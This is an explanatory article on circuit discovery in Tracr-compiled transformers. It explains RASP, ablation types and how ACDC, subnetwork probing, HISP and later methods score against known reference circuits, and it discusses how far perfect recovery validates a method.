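# Circuit discovery on Tracr-compiled transformers, and what near-perfect recovery shows

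## Programs compiled into transformers and how a recovered circuit is scored

A circuit is the subset of a neural network's components and connections that carries out a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuit discovery, the search for such subsets, is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms neural networks learn. Researchers first traced circuits by hand and now also use algorithms that do much of the tracing. This raises the problem of telling whether an algorithm has found the right circuit.

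One way to test a circuit discovery algorithm is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces such networks. It turns a short program, such as one that reverses a list, directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Several discovery algorithms recover these models' circuits without error, but only with some methods of deleting activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an output). Researchers disagree about how much this success matters.

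### Why trained models offer nothing to check against

Training produces a set of weights but no description of the algorithm they implement. The circuit that interpretability researchers have studied most is in the small language model GPT-2. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and then has Mary giving someone a bottle of milk, the model correctly continues with "John". A team led by Kevin Wang traced the circuit for this by hand and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) wrote that circuit out as 1,041 connections and used it as an answer key, though they were open about their misgivings. Hand-traced circuits probably include some connections that do nothing and miss others that matter. Run on its own, this circuit favours the right name over the wrong one by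 a margin of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, so something is missing from it. When an algorithm returns a connection that is absent from such a key, either the algorithm or the key could be wrong.

When the correct circuit isn't known, researchers measure faithfulness instead. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, defines this as whether the circuit still reproduces the behaviour after the experimenter overwrites everything outside it. The whole network passes that test trivially, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also requires minimality. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that small changes in how the overwriting is done can greatly alter the same circuit's score.

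In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to get a reference circuit for scoring a recovered one. Researchers can use circuits curated by humans, which is laborious and may be unreliable, or they can construct a network so that its circuit is known from the start. Tracr takes the second approach, and researchers still use it for this purpose. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), for example, compiles programs with Tracr to get the correct circuits for new benchmark cases.

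### RASP

Tracr compiles programs into transformers, which work roughly as follows. For each token of the input (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), the model keeps a vector of numbers. Interpretability researchers call these vectors, as they change from layer to layer, the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back into it. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of what it reads at the positions it attends to. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention.

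*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a programming language based on this division of labour, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every sequence in a RASP program is as long as the input. The program starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and derives new ones using two kinds of operation.

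Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1, 0, 1 on the input "xyx". This operation is the first step of a program that computes the share of "x" tokens so far. Lindner and colleagues use that program as the running example in their paper on Tracr, and others have since reused it.

Select-aggregate operations correspond to an attention head. `select` takes two sequences, called keys and queries, together with a yes-or-no condition, and returns a square matrix that marks for each query position which key positions satisfy the condition. The proportion program uses `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`, which marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. For three tokens the matrix is

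```
T F F
T T F
T T T
```

For each row, `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the marked positions. The last line of the program, `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`, averages 1, 0, 1 this way and returns 1, 1/2, 2/3. The "previous" tokens include the current one.

Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it, but they did not cover how to produce the concrete weights.

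### How Tracr compiles the proportion program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) supplied that step for a slightly restricted version of RASP. Programs may not combine two selectors with "and" or "or", because a real attention head has no natural counterpart. The programmer must say whether each variable is categorical or numerical, and every input must begin with a beginning-of-sequence token. With some rewriting, all the tasks in the RASP paper still compile.

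Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` as sources, the final result as the sink, and a node for every operation in between. In the proportion program, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `indices`.

Tracr then works out which values each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. With inputs of at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1 and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. It uses simple rules for this and sometimes lists a value that never occurs.

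In the third step, Tracr translates each node independently into a transformer component from a hand-engineered library. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which are lookup tables when both input and output are categorical. A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, where the matrix W_QK determines which positions the head attends to and the matrix W_OV determines what it copies from them.

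A RASP selector either selects a position or doesn't, and it may select none at all. A transformer instead converts attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and forces them to sum to one. Tracr approximates a selector by multiplying the scores by 100, so that a selected position scores 100 and an unselected one 0. When a selector picks *n* positions, each receives a weight of almost exactly 1/*n* and the others receive almost nothing. Where the program needs a fallback, the beginning-of-sequence token scores 50, which is far below a selected position and far above an unselected one, so the head attends to it only when no other position is selected.

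Fourth, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers. `is_x` depends only on the tokens, so it can go into the first MLP. The head that computes `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and has to come later, in the second attention layer. Because every block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP, the model has four layers, of which the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing.

In the fifth step, Tracr assigns each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable and reserved for it in every layer. The proportion model in the paper has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which encode the token's identity, its position, and a constant 1 that the MLPs use as a bias. The other two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

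The sixth step turns this layout into weight matrices for a standard transformer, minus layer normalisation, a rescaling operation that most trained transformers include.

Lindner and colleagues follow one input through the finished model, the tokens x, a, c, x after the beginning-of-sequence token. The two computed dimensions fill up like this:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
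| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The output layer reads the second row. One MLP and one head have done everything.

### Sorting and reversing

The sorting program computes each token's target position and then moves the token there. The target position is the number of smaller tokens in the list. For 3, 1, 2, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1. An attention head can only average across positions, so the program gets the count from an average. The head attends equally to the *w* tokens it should count and to the beginning-of-sequence token, reading a 1 from the beginning-of-sequence token and a 0 from each of the others. The average is 1/(1 + *w*), and the MLP that follows recovers *w* from it. A second head then copies to each position the token whose target position matches. The last MLP is again unused. This version works only for lists without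 repeated tokens, because equal tokens would have the same target position.

Reversal has the same structure. For each position, the program needs the index at the opposite end of the list, which is the length minus the position minus 1, and RASP has to compute the length. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) works through an example with five tokens. The first head attends to every position and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.2 at every position. An MLP inverts this to get 5 and does the subtraction, and a second head copies each token from the opposite index. The first head must attend to later tokens, so the program fails in a model with one-way attention, which most language models use. Tracr uses two-way attention by default.

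Weiss and colleagues calculate that reversal needs two layers with one head each, but the compiled model that Conmy and colleagues used has three layers. The extra layer may be there because Tracr assigns layers by rules of thumb, which Lindner and colleagues say produce correct models that are sometimes larger than necessary.

Weiss and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of the predicted size to reverse lists. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and its second head attended as the program prescribes. The program calls for uniform attention in the first head, but that head favoured the last position, so the model apparently computed the length another way. The RASP program would therefore have been the wrong ground truth for that trained model, even on a task this small. This problem cannot arise with a compiled model, because its weights come from the program.

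### What the weights of a compiled model look like

Much of the later argument about compiled models concerns how Tracr lays out variables in its fifth step. Each variable gets its own orthogonal subspace, so no two variables overlap. In the proportion model, for example, the dimension for `is_x` carries only `is_x`. Lindner and colleagues expect real models to pack their variables more tightly and reuse dimensions, and they trained compressed versions of their own models to imitate this.

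Categorical variables are one-hot, so a variable with *k* possible values occupies *k* dimensions, with a 1 in one and 0 in the rest. For example, the token "a" is a 1 in the dimension labelled `tokens:a`. A numerical variable such as `frac_prevs` takes a single dimension, which holds its value. Both kinds of variable line up with the coordinate axes, so a person can read the state of the computation from the activations.

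Most of the weights are exactly zero, too, because of the layout. The head in the proportion model only has to move one number from the `is_x` dimension to the `frac_prevs` dimension, so only one of the 14 × 14 = 196 entries in its W_OV matrix has to be nonzero. Gupta and colleagues plotted the weights of an MLP matrix from a compiled proportion model beside those of the same matrix from a transformer trained on the task, and the two distributions look very different. Most activations in compiled models are also zero.

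### Nodes, edges and ablation

To search for a circuit, researchers represent the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from one node to a later node that reads its output. Because all components add to the same residual stream, a node can read from every earlier node, so the number of edges grows quickly with the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

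The proportion model is much smaller. Leaving out the idle layers, Miller and colleagues count four nodes: the input, one MLP, one head and the output. The reference circuit is the set of edges (or nodes) that count as correct when someone scores a discovery method, and every other edge in the graph is an off-circuit edge. For example, the edge from the proportion model's MLP straight to the output is off-circuit. It exists because the output node can read from any earlier node, but the output layer takes its answer from `frac_prevs`, where that MLP writes nothing. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuits have 10 edges for the proportion program and 15 for reversal. These totals depend partly on the software used, since Miller and colleagues' software leaves out some kinds of edge that Conmy and colleagues' software counts.

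Discovery methods test whether an edge matters by ablation, which means overwriting an activation to remove the information it carries. Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of those nodes receives.

The experimenter also has to choose what to write in place of the original. Zero ablation writes zeros. Mean ablation writes the average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation writes the activation that the same component produces on a different, "corrupted" input. Miller and colleagues list an example pair for the proportion task, with y, x, z, x, w as the clean input and z, w, w, y, x as the corrupted one. Suppose an experimenter ablates the edge along which the head reads `is_x`. The arithmetic can be done by hand (the mean here is over these two inputs only):

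| Ablation | What the head reads as `is_x` | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.17, 0.25, 0.3 |
| Resample | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2 |

All of them damage the output, so all of them would flag this edge as important. But the resample result depends on which corrupted input is drawn. If the corrupted input had contained x's in the same places as the clean one, the output would not have changed, so experimenters average over many pairs.

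The choice of ablation also affects how much information is removed. Zero ablation removes everything an activation carries, while mean and resample ablation remove only what differs between inputs. Many researchers prefer mean and resample ablation for trained models because they consider zero an arbitrary value in those models, one that can push the model into states it never otherwise enters. Conmy and colleagues used resample ablation by default and repeated their experiments with zero ablation.

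### Reading an AUC

Given a reference circuit, a discovery method can be scored as a classifier that keeps or discards each edge of the graph. The true positive rate is the share of reference edges it keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of off-circuit edges it keeps. Every method has a setting that controls how strict it is, so Conmy and colleagues ran each method over a range of settings and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The score is the area under that curve (AUC), which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

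Suppose a graph has ten edges, four of them in the reference circuit. A method ranks the edges by importance, placing two reference edges first, then one off-circuit edge, then the other two reference edges, then the other five off-circuit edges. Keeping only the top two edges gives a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0. Recovering all four reference edges requires keeping the top five, which include one off-circuit edge, so the rates become 1 and 1/6. The area under the ROC curve is 22/24, or about 0.92. This is also the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, since there are 24 ways to pair a reference edge with an off-circuit edge, and the method ranks the reference edge higher in 22 of them.

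An AUC far below 0.5 on a compiled model can mean that the method could not separate the edges at all, rather than that it ranked them backwards. Some methods return a finished circuit at each setting instead of a full ranking, which leaves gaps in the curve. Conmy and colleagues filled these gaps pessimistically, as if every wrong edge in the gap had been added before any right one. If the method above had jumped from keeping no edges to keeping the top five, its AUC would drop to 0.83. A method that jumped from no edges to all ten would score 0, although it had put nothing in the wrong order.

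An AUC of 1.0, called perfect recovery, means that at some setting the method keeps every edge of the reference circuit and no others. The AUC does not show which setting that is. Researchers studying a trained model have no reference circuit to compare against, so they have to choose a setting some other way.

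## What ACDC, subnetwork probing and head-importance scores recovered

Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods on two compiled models, one for the proportion program and one for the reversal program. They designed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) and adapted subnetwork probing (SP) and the head importance score for pruning (HISP) from work with other aims. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, and SP found all the right nodes but not the right edges. Both did so only with zero ablation. With resample ablation, no method recovered either circuit at the level of heads and MLPs.

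### How ACDC removes edges

ACDC needs a computational graph, a set of inputs on which the model performs the task, a corrupted partner for each input, and a threshold τ. It begins with the whole graph and works backwards:

1. Pick the next node, starting with the output. ACDC reaches a node only after it has dealt with every node that reads from it.
2. Pick one of the edges entering that node. By default, edges from later layers come first.
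3. Remove the edge tentatively by writing the corrupted activation (or a zero) in its place. Edges that ACDC has already discarded stay out.
4. Measure how far the output now is from the full model's output. If the distance has grown by less than τ, discard the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

The run ends when ACDC has tried every edge. If G is the full model, H the circuit as it stands and D the distance averaged over the inputs, then ACDC discards an edge *e* when

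```
D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ
```

For language models, D is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the circuit's predictions match the full model's and positive otherwise, so a circuit can't score better than the model it came from.

The proportion model is small enough to follow through a whole run. Without the idle layers, and with everything a head reads from one component treated as a single edge, the graph has six edges. Take the input y, x, z, x, w again, for which the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4. With zero ablation, and squared error summed over the five positions as the distance, the run goes like this:

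| Edge tested | Output without it | Rise in error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| head to output | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.77 | keep |
| MLP to output | unchanged | 0 | discard |
| input to output | unchanged | 0 | discard |
| MLP to head | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.77 | keep |
| input to head | 0.33 at every position | 0.17 | keep |
| input to MLP | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.77 | keep |

In the fifth row, the head has lost its information about positions, so it attends equally to all six tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence token. Two of the six are x's. The four edges that remain are the ones the program uses. Any positive threshold up to 0.17 would have given the same circuit, because the other two edges contribute exactly nothing.

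ACDC works backwards from the output, so it tests the edges leaving a node before the edges entering it. Once it has discarded every outgoing edge, the incoming edges can no longer affect the output, so it discards them too.

The threshold τ limits only how much each removal can increase the KL divergence from the full model, so if ACDC discards *m* edges, the final circuit's divergence can be almost *m* × τ. In one run on GPT-2's name-completion task with τ just under 0.004, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, so the threshold guaranteed only that the KL divergence would stay below about 129. The hand-traced circuit for that task has a KL divergence of 0.44, so this bound is too loose to be useful, and the circuit has to be evaluated separately.

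Each test also depends on what ACDC has already discarded. Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which they tested a node's incoming edges sometimes changed the result. The procedure is also slow because every edge needs its own run of the model. In their course notes on the method, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) consider this too much computation for larger models.

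### The learned mask of subnetwork probing

Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021 as a way of finding which parts of a network hold linguistic information. They learned a mask that switched off as many of the network's weights as possible, and then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the linguistic information from what was left. Conmy and colleagues dropped the probe and applied the mask to activations instead of weights. Each component gets a mask value *z* between 0 and 1, and later components receive

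```
z × (its activation on the clean input) + (1 − z) × (the replacement)
```

The replacement depends on the type of ablation. With zero ablation, for example, setting *z* = 0.7 shrinks a component's output to 70% of its normal size.

Gradient descent then adjusts all the mask values together to minimise the distance between the masked model's output and the target output, plus a penalty on the components that remain switched on. At the end of training the mask becomes binary, so each component is either in the circuit or out of it. A coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Each value of λ needs a new training run. In one experiment on a trained model, Conmy and colleagues used 32 values between 0.01 and 250.

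Subnetwork probing (SP) can weigh components against each other in a way ACDC can't, because ACDC never revisits a decision. But SP masks nodes rather than edges, so if it keeps the proportion model's MLP because the head depends on it, it also keeps the MLP's useless connection to the output.

### HISP and attribution patching

Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed HISP in 2019 to choose which attention heads to delete from a model so that it takes less compute to run. They multiplied each head's output by a factor, normally 1, and calculated how quickly the model's loss changes as that factor changes. A head whose factor barely affects the loss is a candidate for deletion.

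Conmy and colleagues extended the score to MLPs and to the separate query, key and value vectors of each head. They also replaced the loss with whatever metric the task used, and allowed for resample ablation. Their score for a component C is

```
I_C = (1/n) Σ | (C(x_i) − C(x'_i)) · ∂F(x_i)/∂C(x_i) |
```

Here x_i is a clean input, x'_i its corrupted partner, *n* the number of inputs and F the metric. The bracket is the change that ablation would make to the component's output, and the derivative is the metric's sensitivity to that output. Their product estimates how much ablating the component would change the metric. For zero ablation, C(x'_i) drops out. Conmy and colleagues normalised the scores layer by layer, ranked the components and kept the top *k*.

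Without the absolute value, the HISP formula is attribution patching, a fast approximation to ablation that multiplies a gradient by the difference between a clean and a corrupted activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* takes the gradient on the corrupted input and estimates the effect of restoring the clean activation, whereas HISP takes the gradient on the clean input. ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge. The attribution patching estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to Atkinson and Prakash.

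The absolute value matters when a component's effect varies in sign. Suppose ablating a component raises the metric by 0.5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. Averaged attribution patching gives it a score of 0, which makes it look irrelevant, while HISP gives it 0.5.

Both methods rely on gradients, which describe only the effect of a small change. In the reversal program, for example, the last head puts practically all its attention weight on one token, which scores 100 while the others score 0. A small change to the head's query barely moves that weight, so the gradient is almost zero. But replacing the query entirely can make the head attend to the wrong token and ruin the output. A first-order estimate would therefore rate a connection as unimportant even though the program can't work without it.

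### Scoring node methods on edges

ACDC returns edges, while SP and HISP return nodes. To compare them, Conmy and colleagues treated SP and HISP as returning every edge between two nodes the method kept.

This conversion puts SP and HISP at a disadvantage. All four nodes in the six-edge graph above belong to the circuit. If SP or HISP correctly keeps all four, it also gets all six edges, including the two that ACDC discarded, and it can't remove those two without losing a node that the program needs. SP and HISP can reach a perfect edge score only if the reference circuit contains every edge between its nodes. Conmy and colleagues therefore also scored all three methods on nodes, which they considered fairer to SP and HISP.

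### Setting up the two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues used the same proportion model as Lindner and colleagues, and took the reversal model from the examples in Tracr's code repository. A compiled model outputs a list, not a probability distribution, so KL divergence doesn't apply. Conmy and colleagues instead used a squared-error metric, the L2 distance between the circuit's output list and the correct one. For reversal, they computed it on one-hot vectors.

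Conmy and colleagues made the corrupted inputs by shuffling the dataset so that each input was paired with a different one. The third token of any input has the same position as the third token of its partner, so replacing its position information with the partner's changes nothing. Resample ablation would therefore class every edge that carries only position information as unimportant, although both programs depend on such edges. To avoid this, they randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs.

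AutoCircuit's *Reverse official*, a documentation page for the software of Miller and colleagues, spells out the 15-edge reference circuit for reversal in a more compact form with ten edges:

- The input feeds the value side of the first head.
- The first head and the input feed the first MLP.
- The first MLP and the input feed the second MLP, which feeds the third.
- The third MLP supplies the last head's query, and the input supplies its key and value.
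- The last head feeds the output.

These edges follow the steps of the RASP program. The first head's query and key don't appear because the head attends to every position equally even when they are zero. The listing places the last head in a fourth layer, although Conmy and colleagues say the model has three.

### The scores

Conmy and colleagues report these AUCs for the two programs:

| Method | Ablation | Edges, proportion | Edges, reversal | Nodes, proportion | Nodes, reversal |
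|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | zero | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SP | zero | 0.829 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HISP | zero | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.909 | 0.750 |
| ACDC | resample | 0.679 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.312 |
| SP | resample | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.818 | 0.375 |
| HISP | resample | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.909 | 0.750 |

Six of the 24 scores are perfect, all with zero ablation. ACDC has four of them, SP has two, and HISP has none.

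Most of the variation comes from the choice of ablation. The clearest case is the reversal program, where replacing zero ablation with resample ablation lowers ACDC's edge score from 1.000 to 0.200, even though the model, algorithm and reference circuit stay the same. SP's score falls from 0.801 to 0.193. Miller and colleagues attribute the low scores to a reference circuit that suits zero ablation, and AutoCircuit lists only two edges that reversal needs under resample ablation. Whatever the cause, the claim "ACDC recovers the circuits of compiled models" is false unless it specifies the ablation. Conmy and colleagues specify it in their conclusion, claiming full recovery only for ACDC with zero activations.

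Scoring edges instead of nodes makes the most difference for SP. With zero ablation, SP identifies the right nodes in both programs, so its imperfect edge scores must come at least partly from converting nodes to edges. A method that went straight from an empty circuit to exactly the right nodes would get an edge AUC of 0.829 if about 17% of the off-circuit edges ran between those nodes. SP's edge scores on these models mostly reflect its inability to drop an edge without dropping a node, so they are poor evidence that it misidentified the circuit.

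ACDC's advantage over the other methods also disappears with resample ablation. On the proportion program, it ties with HISP on edges and comes last on nodes. On the reversal program, HISP beats it by a wide margin on both edges and nodes.

Zero ablation gave perfect scores on the compiled programs but did worse on trained models. When ACDC minimised KL divergence on GPT-2's name-completion task, its edge score was 0.539 with zero ablation and 0.869 with resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues concluded that researchers should generally avoid zero ablation.

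### Two puzzles in the published figures

HISP's scores under the two ablations match to three decimal places on both programs, for both nodes and edges. The formula doesn't explain this, since the corrupted activation appears in only one version. With KL divergence as the metric, HISP's edge scores also match on two trained-model tasks, at 0.805 for completing Python docstrings and 0.693 for picking a year later than a given one. On the name-completion task they differ slightly, at 0.789 and 0.792, so Conmy and colleagues probably didn't copy one set of results into the other table.

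One possible explanation is the point at which HISP takes its gradient. On a clean input, a compiled model gives almost exactly the right answer, so the squared error is at its minimum, where the slope is zero. Every component's score would then be close to zero whichever replacement the formula used, and the ranking would depend on rounding errors and layer-by-layer normalisation. If so, HISP's scores on these programs are weak evidence of how well it works with a metric that has a usable gradient. A coding error could also have produced the coincidence. Conmy and colleagues' public repository, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, includes the scripts that turned logged runs into ROC curves. According to its to-do list, many of the SP tests were out of date and the developers had skipped them.

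In the main text of the latest version of their paper, from October 2023, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC did best on the reversal program. Their table for resample ablation, the paper's default, contradicts this, with ACDC scoring 0.200 on edges and HISP 0.577. The claim is correct for zero ablation, where ACDC scores 1.000 and no other method gets above 0.801.

### ACDC on individual neurons

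Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a much finer graph, with nodes for individual neurons and individual dimensions of the residual stream. An earlier version of the paper gives the details for the proportion program. With a shuffled dataset as the corrupted inputs and a threshold of τ = 0.1, ACDC kept exactly the parts of the MLP and the attention head that compute the proportions, and the circuit's output matched the full model's. Any positive threshold would have given the same result. On the reversal program, ACDC also kept only the components that the task requires.

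These runs used resample ablation and seem inconsistent with the low scores in the table, but the researchers checked them against a different standard. In the neuron-level runs, they compared ACDC's graph with the minimal set of neurons and dimensions that the program needs, and they describe this graph as finer than the reference circuits they used elsewhere. The AUCs measure agreement with the circuits of 10 and 15 edges, so ACDC could find everything that affected the output under resample ablation and still score lower for leaving out some of those edges.

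The neuron-level result is also harder to check. It has no AUC and no comparison with SP or HISP. Conmy and colleagues ran the experiment in a separate software framework and note that their main code can't reproduce it yet. Neuron-level experiments are still unfinished on the to-do list of *Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

### How the compiled programs affected ACDC's reputation

Atkinson and Prakash, who go by the resample scores, call ACDC's performance quite poor on reversal and underwhelming on the proportion program. They quote an average AUC across all tasks of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for SP, both from an earlier version of the ACDC paper. In the latest version, the edge scores for resample ablation with task-specific metrics average 0.58 for ACDC, 0.64 for SP and 0.72 for HISP over five tasks.

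The two compiled programs account for much of ACDC's low average. On the three trained-model tasks, ACDC averages 0.67, still behind HISP at 0.79 and SP at 0.82. If zero-ablation scores replaced the resample-ablation scores for the compiled programs, ACDC's five-task average would rise to 0.80, ahead of HISP and roughly level with SP.

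## The view that perfect recovery validates a discovery method

ACDC's scores on compiled models were mixed, but the developers of at least three later discovery methods also tested their methods on Tracr programs and reported perfect recovery. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) present their Tracr runs as a validation of their method and describe such validation as common practice.

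This view treats circuit recovery as a known-answer test, like checking a new scale with a one-kilogram standard. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly for this purpose. They compare interpretability researchers to people developing a microscope lens without a familiar object to view through it. Compiled models would supply such objects, and a library of them could eventually give interpretability tools a quantitative benchmark.

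### What a known answer adds

Hand-traced circuits, the main alternative answer key, can be wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) compared their method's results with the hand-traced circuit for completing Python docstrings. That circuit includes two first-layer attention heads that their method left out, which counted as two errors. But Conmy and colleagues had already examined these heads using ACDC, other algorithms and manual inspection, and concluded that they don't matter on this task, so the method was probably right to leave them out.

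Faithfulness can be measured without knowing the correct circuit, but similarly faithful circuits can contain different edges. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) ran their method on GPT-2 twelve times per task, changing only the random starting point. The twelve circuits for each task were about the same size and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Yet any two of them usually shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. Some of the edges they didn't share may be interchangeable and others may be mistakes, but faithfulness scores can't distinguish the two. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can match the model's output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it.

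On a compiled model, anyone can list the edges a method missed and the edges it wrongly kept, and can settle any dispute by reading the weights instead of trusting a researcher's interpretation of what a head does. Earlier researchers had created known answers for image classifiers by altering the training data, for example by making a picture's background predict its label. According to Lindner and colleagues, this establishes the correct explanation for only part of the model, whereas Tracr establishes it for the whole model.

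Compiled models are also about the easiest case a discovery method will meet, because they are tiny and do nothing except the task. If a method can't find the one MLP and one head that compute a proportion, there seems to be little reason to trust what it returns from the 32,000 edges of GPT-2.

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, resembles subnetwork probing but learns a mask for every edge instead of every node. Its training also pushes the share of removed edges towards a target.

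They compiled the proportion and reversal programs, used zero ablation as Conmy and colleagues did, and recovered both reference circuits exactly. Each run took less than five minutes on one GPU. The method is very similar to subnetwork probing, so its success in getting every edge right supports the explanation that masking nodes limited subnetwork probing.

The two programs needed different settings. For the proportion program, Bhaskar and colleagues trained the masks for 720 steps with a target of removing 92% of the edges. Reversal was harder. At first they found it easy to remove too few edges or too many, and they solved this by training for 6,000 steps with a target of 102%. (No run can reach such a target, but runs tend to settle a little below whatever number the user sets.)

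### Autoencoder codes

O'Neill and Bui identify circuits without ablating anything. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each head's output using a few learned features, on about ten examples. Half of these require the circuit, and the other half look similar but have no correct answer. For each example, they record each head's most active feature. They assign a head to the circuit if many of its recorded features occur only in examples that require the circuit.

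O'Neill and Bui report an AUC of 1.0 on four compiled programs, which perform reversal, proportion, sorting, and sorting by frequency. This adds to the earlier results because all of ACDC's perfect scores depended on zero ablation, whereas this method uses no ablation, so that choice can't explain its success. The method does depend on how the experimenter constructs the negative examples used for contrast. O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds of negative example on a trained model whose task was to complete a year later than a given one, and the choice clearly affected the score.

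### Learned masks on neurons

Mondorf and colleagues work at a finer level, learning a mask for each neuron's output. Each mask's value comes from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, which becomes steeper during training until the value is practically either 0 or 1. The training objective resembles that of subnetwork probing and includes a penalty on circuit size.

The four compiled string-editing programs are copy, reverse, swap (which exchanges the first and last tokens) and echo (which repeats the last token). The copy model has one layer and a 15-dimensional residual stream, while the swap model has six layers and 74 dimensions. All four used the same settings, except that echo needed 200 passes through the data instead of 50.

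For copy, reverse and swap, the method recovered every neuron in the compiled circuit. For echo, the compiled program itself gives the right answer only 42% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues don't explain why, but a RASP sequence is always as long as the input and echo's output is one token longer, which may be the reason. The recovered echo circuit reproduced the model's behaviour completely, including the wrong answers. A discovery method should do this, because it is meant to find what the model computes rather than what the programmer wanted.

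It's less clear that the method found every echo neuron. In their main text, Mondorf and colleagues claim perfect recovery of the neurons in all four programs. In the appendix, they claim it for copy, reverse and swap, but say only that the echo circuit is fully faithful. Full faithfulness is a weaker claim, because a circuit with superfluous neurons can also be fully faithful.

Mondorf and colleagues' reversal run also shows that, although a compiled model's weights are known for certain, people still have to decide which parts of the computation belong in the reference circuit. They ignored the beginning-of-sequence position, the only position where their model's first attention layer is active, so they pruned that whole layer and still counted the circuit as fully recovered. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit for reversal, however, includes the first head.

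### What a failure proves

The known-answer argument claims that a method that fails on a compiled model has a fault, and that a method that succeeds there can be trusted elsewhere. The first claim is much stronger, although it needs some qualification.

Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might rely on features that trained models have and compiled models lack. Such a method could fail on every Tracr program and still work on GPT-2. They don't give an example. A developer who explained a failure this way would have to say which feature is missing and show that the method depends on it.

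More often, it will be unclear what has failed. O'Neill and Bui note that edge attribution patching can't use KL divergence as its metric, because the gradient is zero when a model is compared with itself. If a zero gradient also explains HISP's low scores on the compiled programs, the problem is the combination of HISP with squared error, and a different metric might fix it.

A bad score therefore counts against the algorithm, its metric, the type of ablation and the reference circuit together, and the experimenter still has to find out which is responsible. This is easiest on a compiled model, where the experimenter can change one of them at a time and check the result against the weights. Until someone has done so, a bad score is a reason to suspect the method, but it doesn't show that the method is faulty.

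### How much a pass should raise confidence

Lindner and colleagues themselves ask researchers to treat success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Call a method reliable if it finds the right circuits in trained models. Then

```
odds of reliable     odds of reliable     P(pass if reliable)
after a pass      =  before the test   ×  ---------------------

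P(pass if unreliable)
```

What counts is the ratio on the right. If unreliable methods pass almost as often as reliable ones, the ratio is close to 1 and a pass changes very little, however perfect the score. The following numbers are invented for illustration and assume that the developer starts out 50% confident:

| | Easy test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable methods that pass | 98% | 98% |
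| Unreliable methods that pass | 90% | 20% |
| Confidence after a pass | 52% | 83% |
| Confidence after a failure | 17% | 2% |

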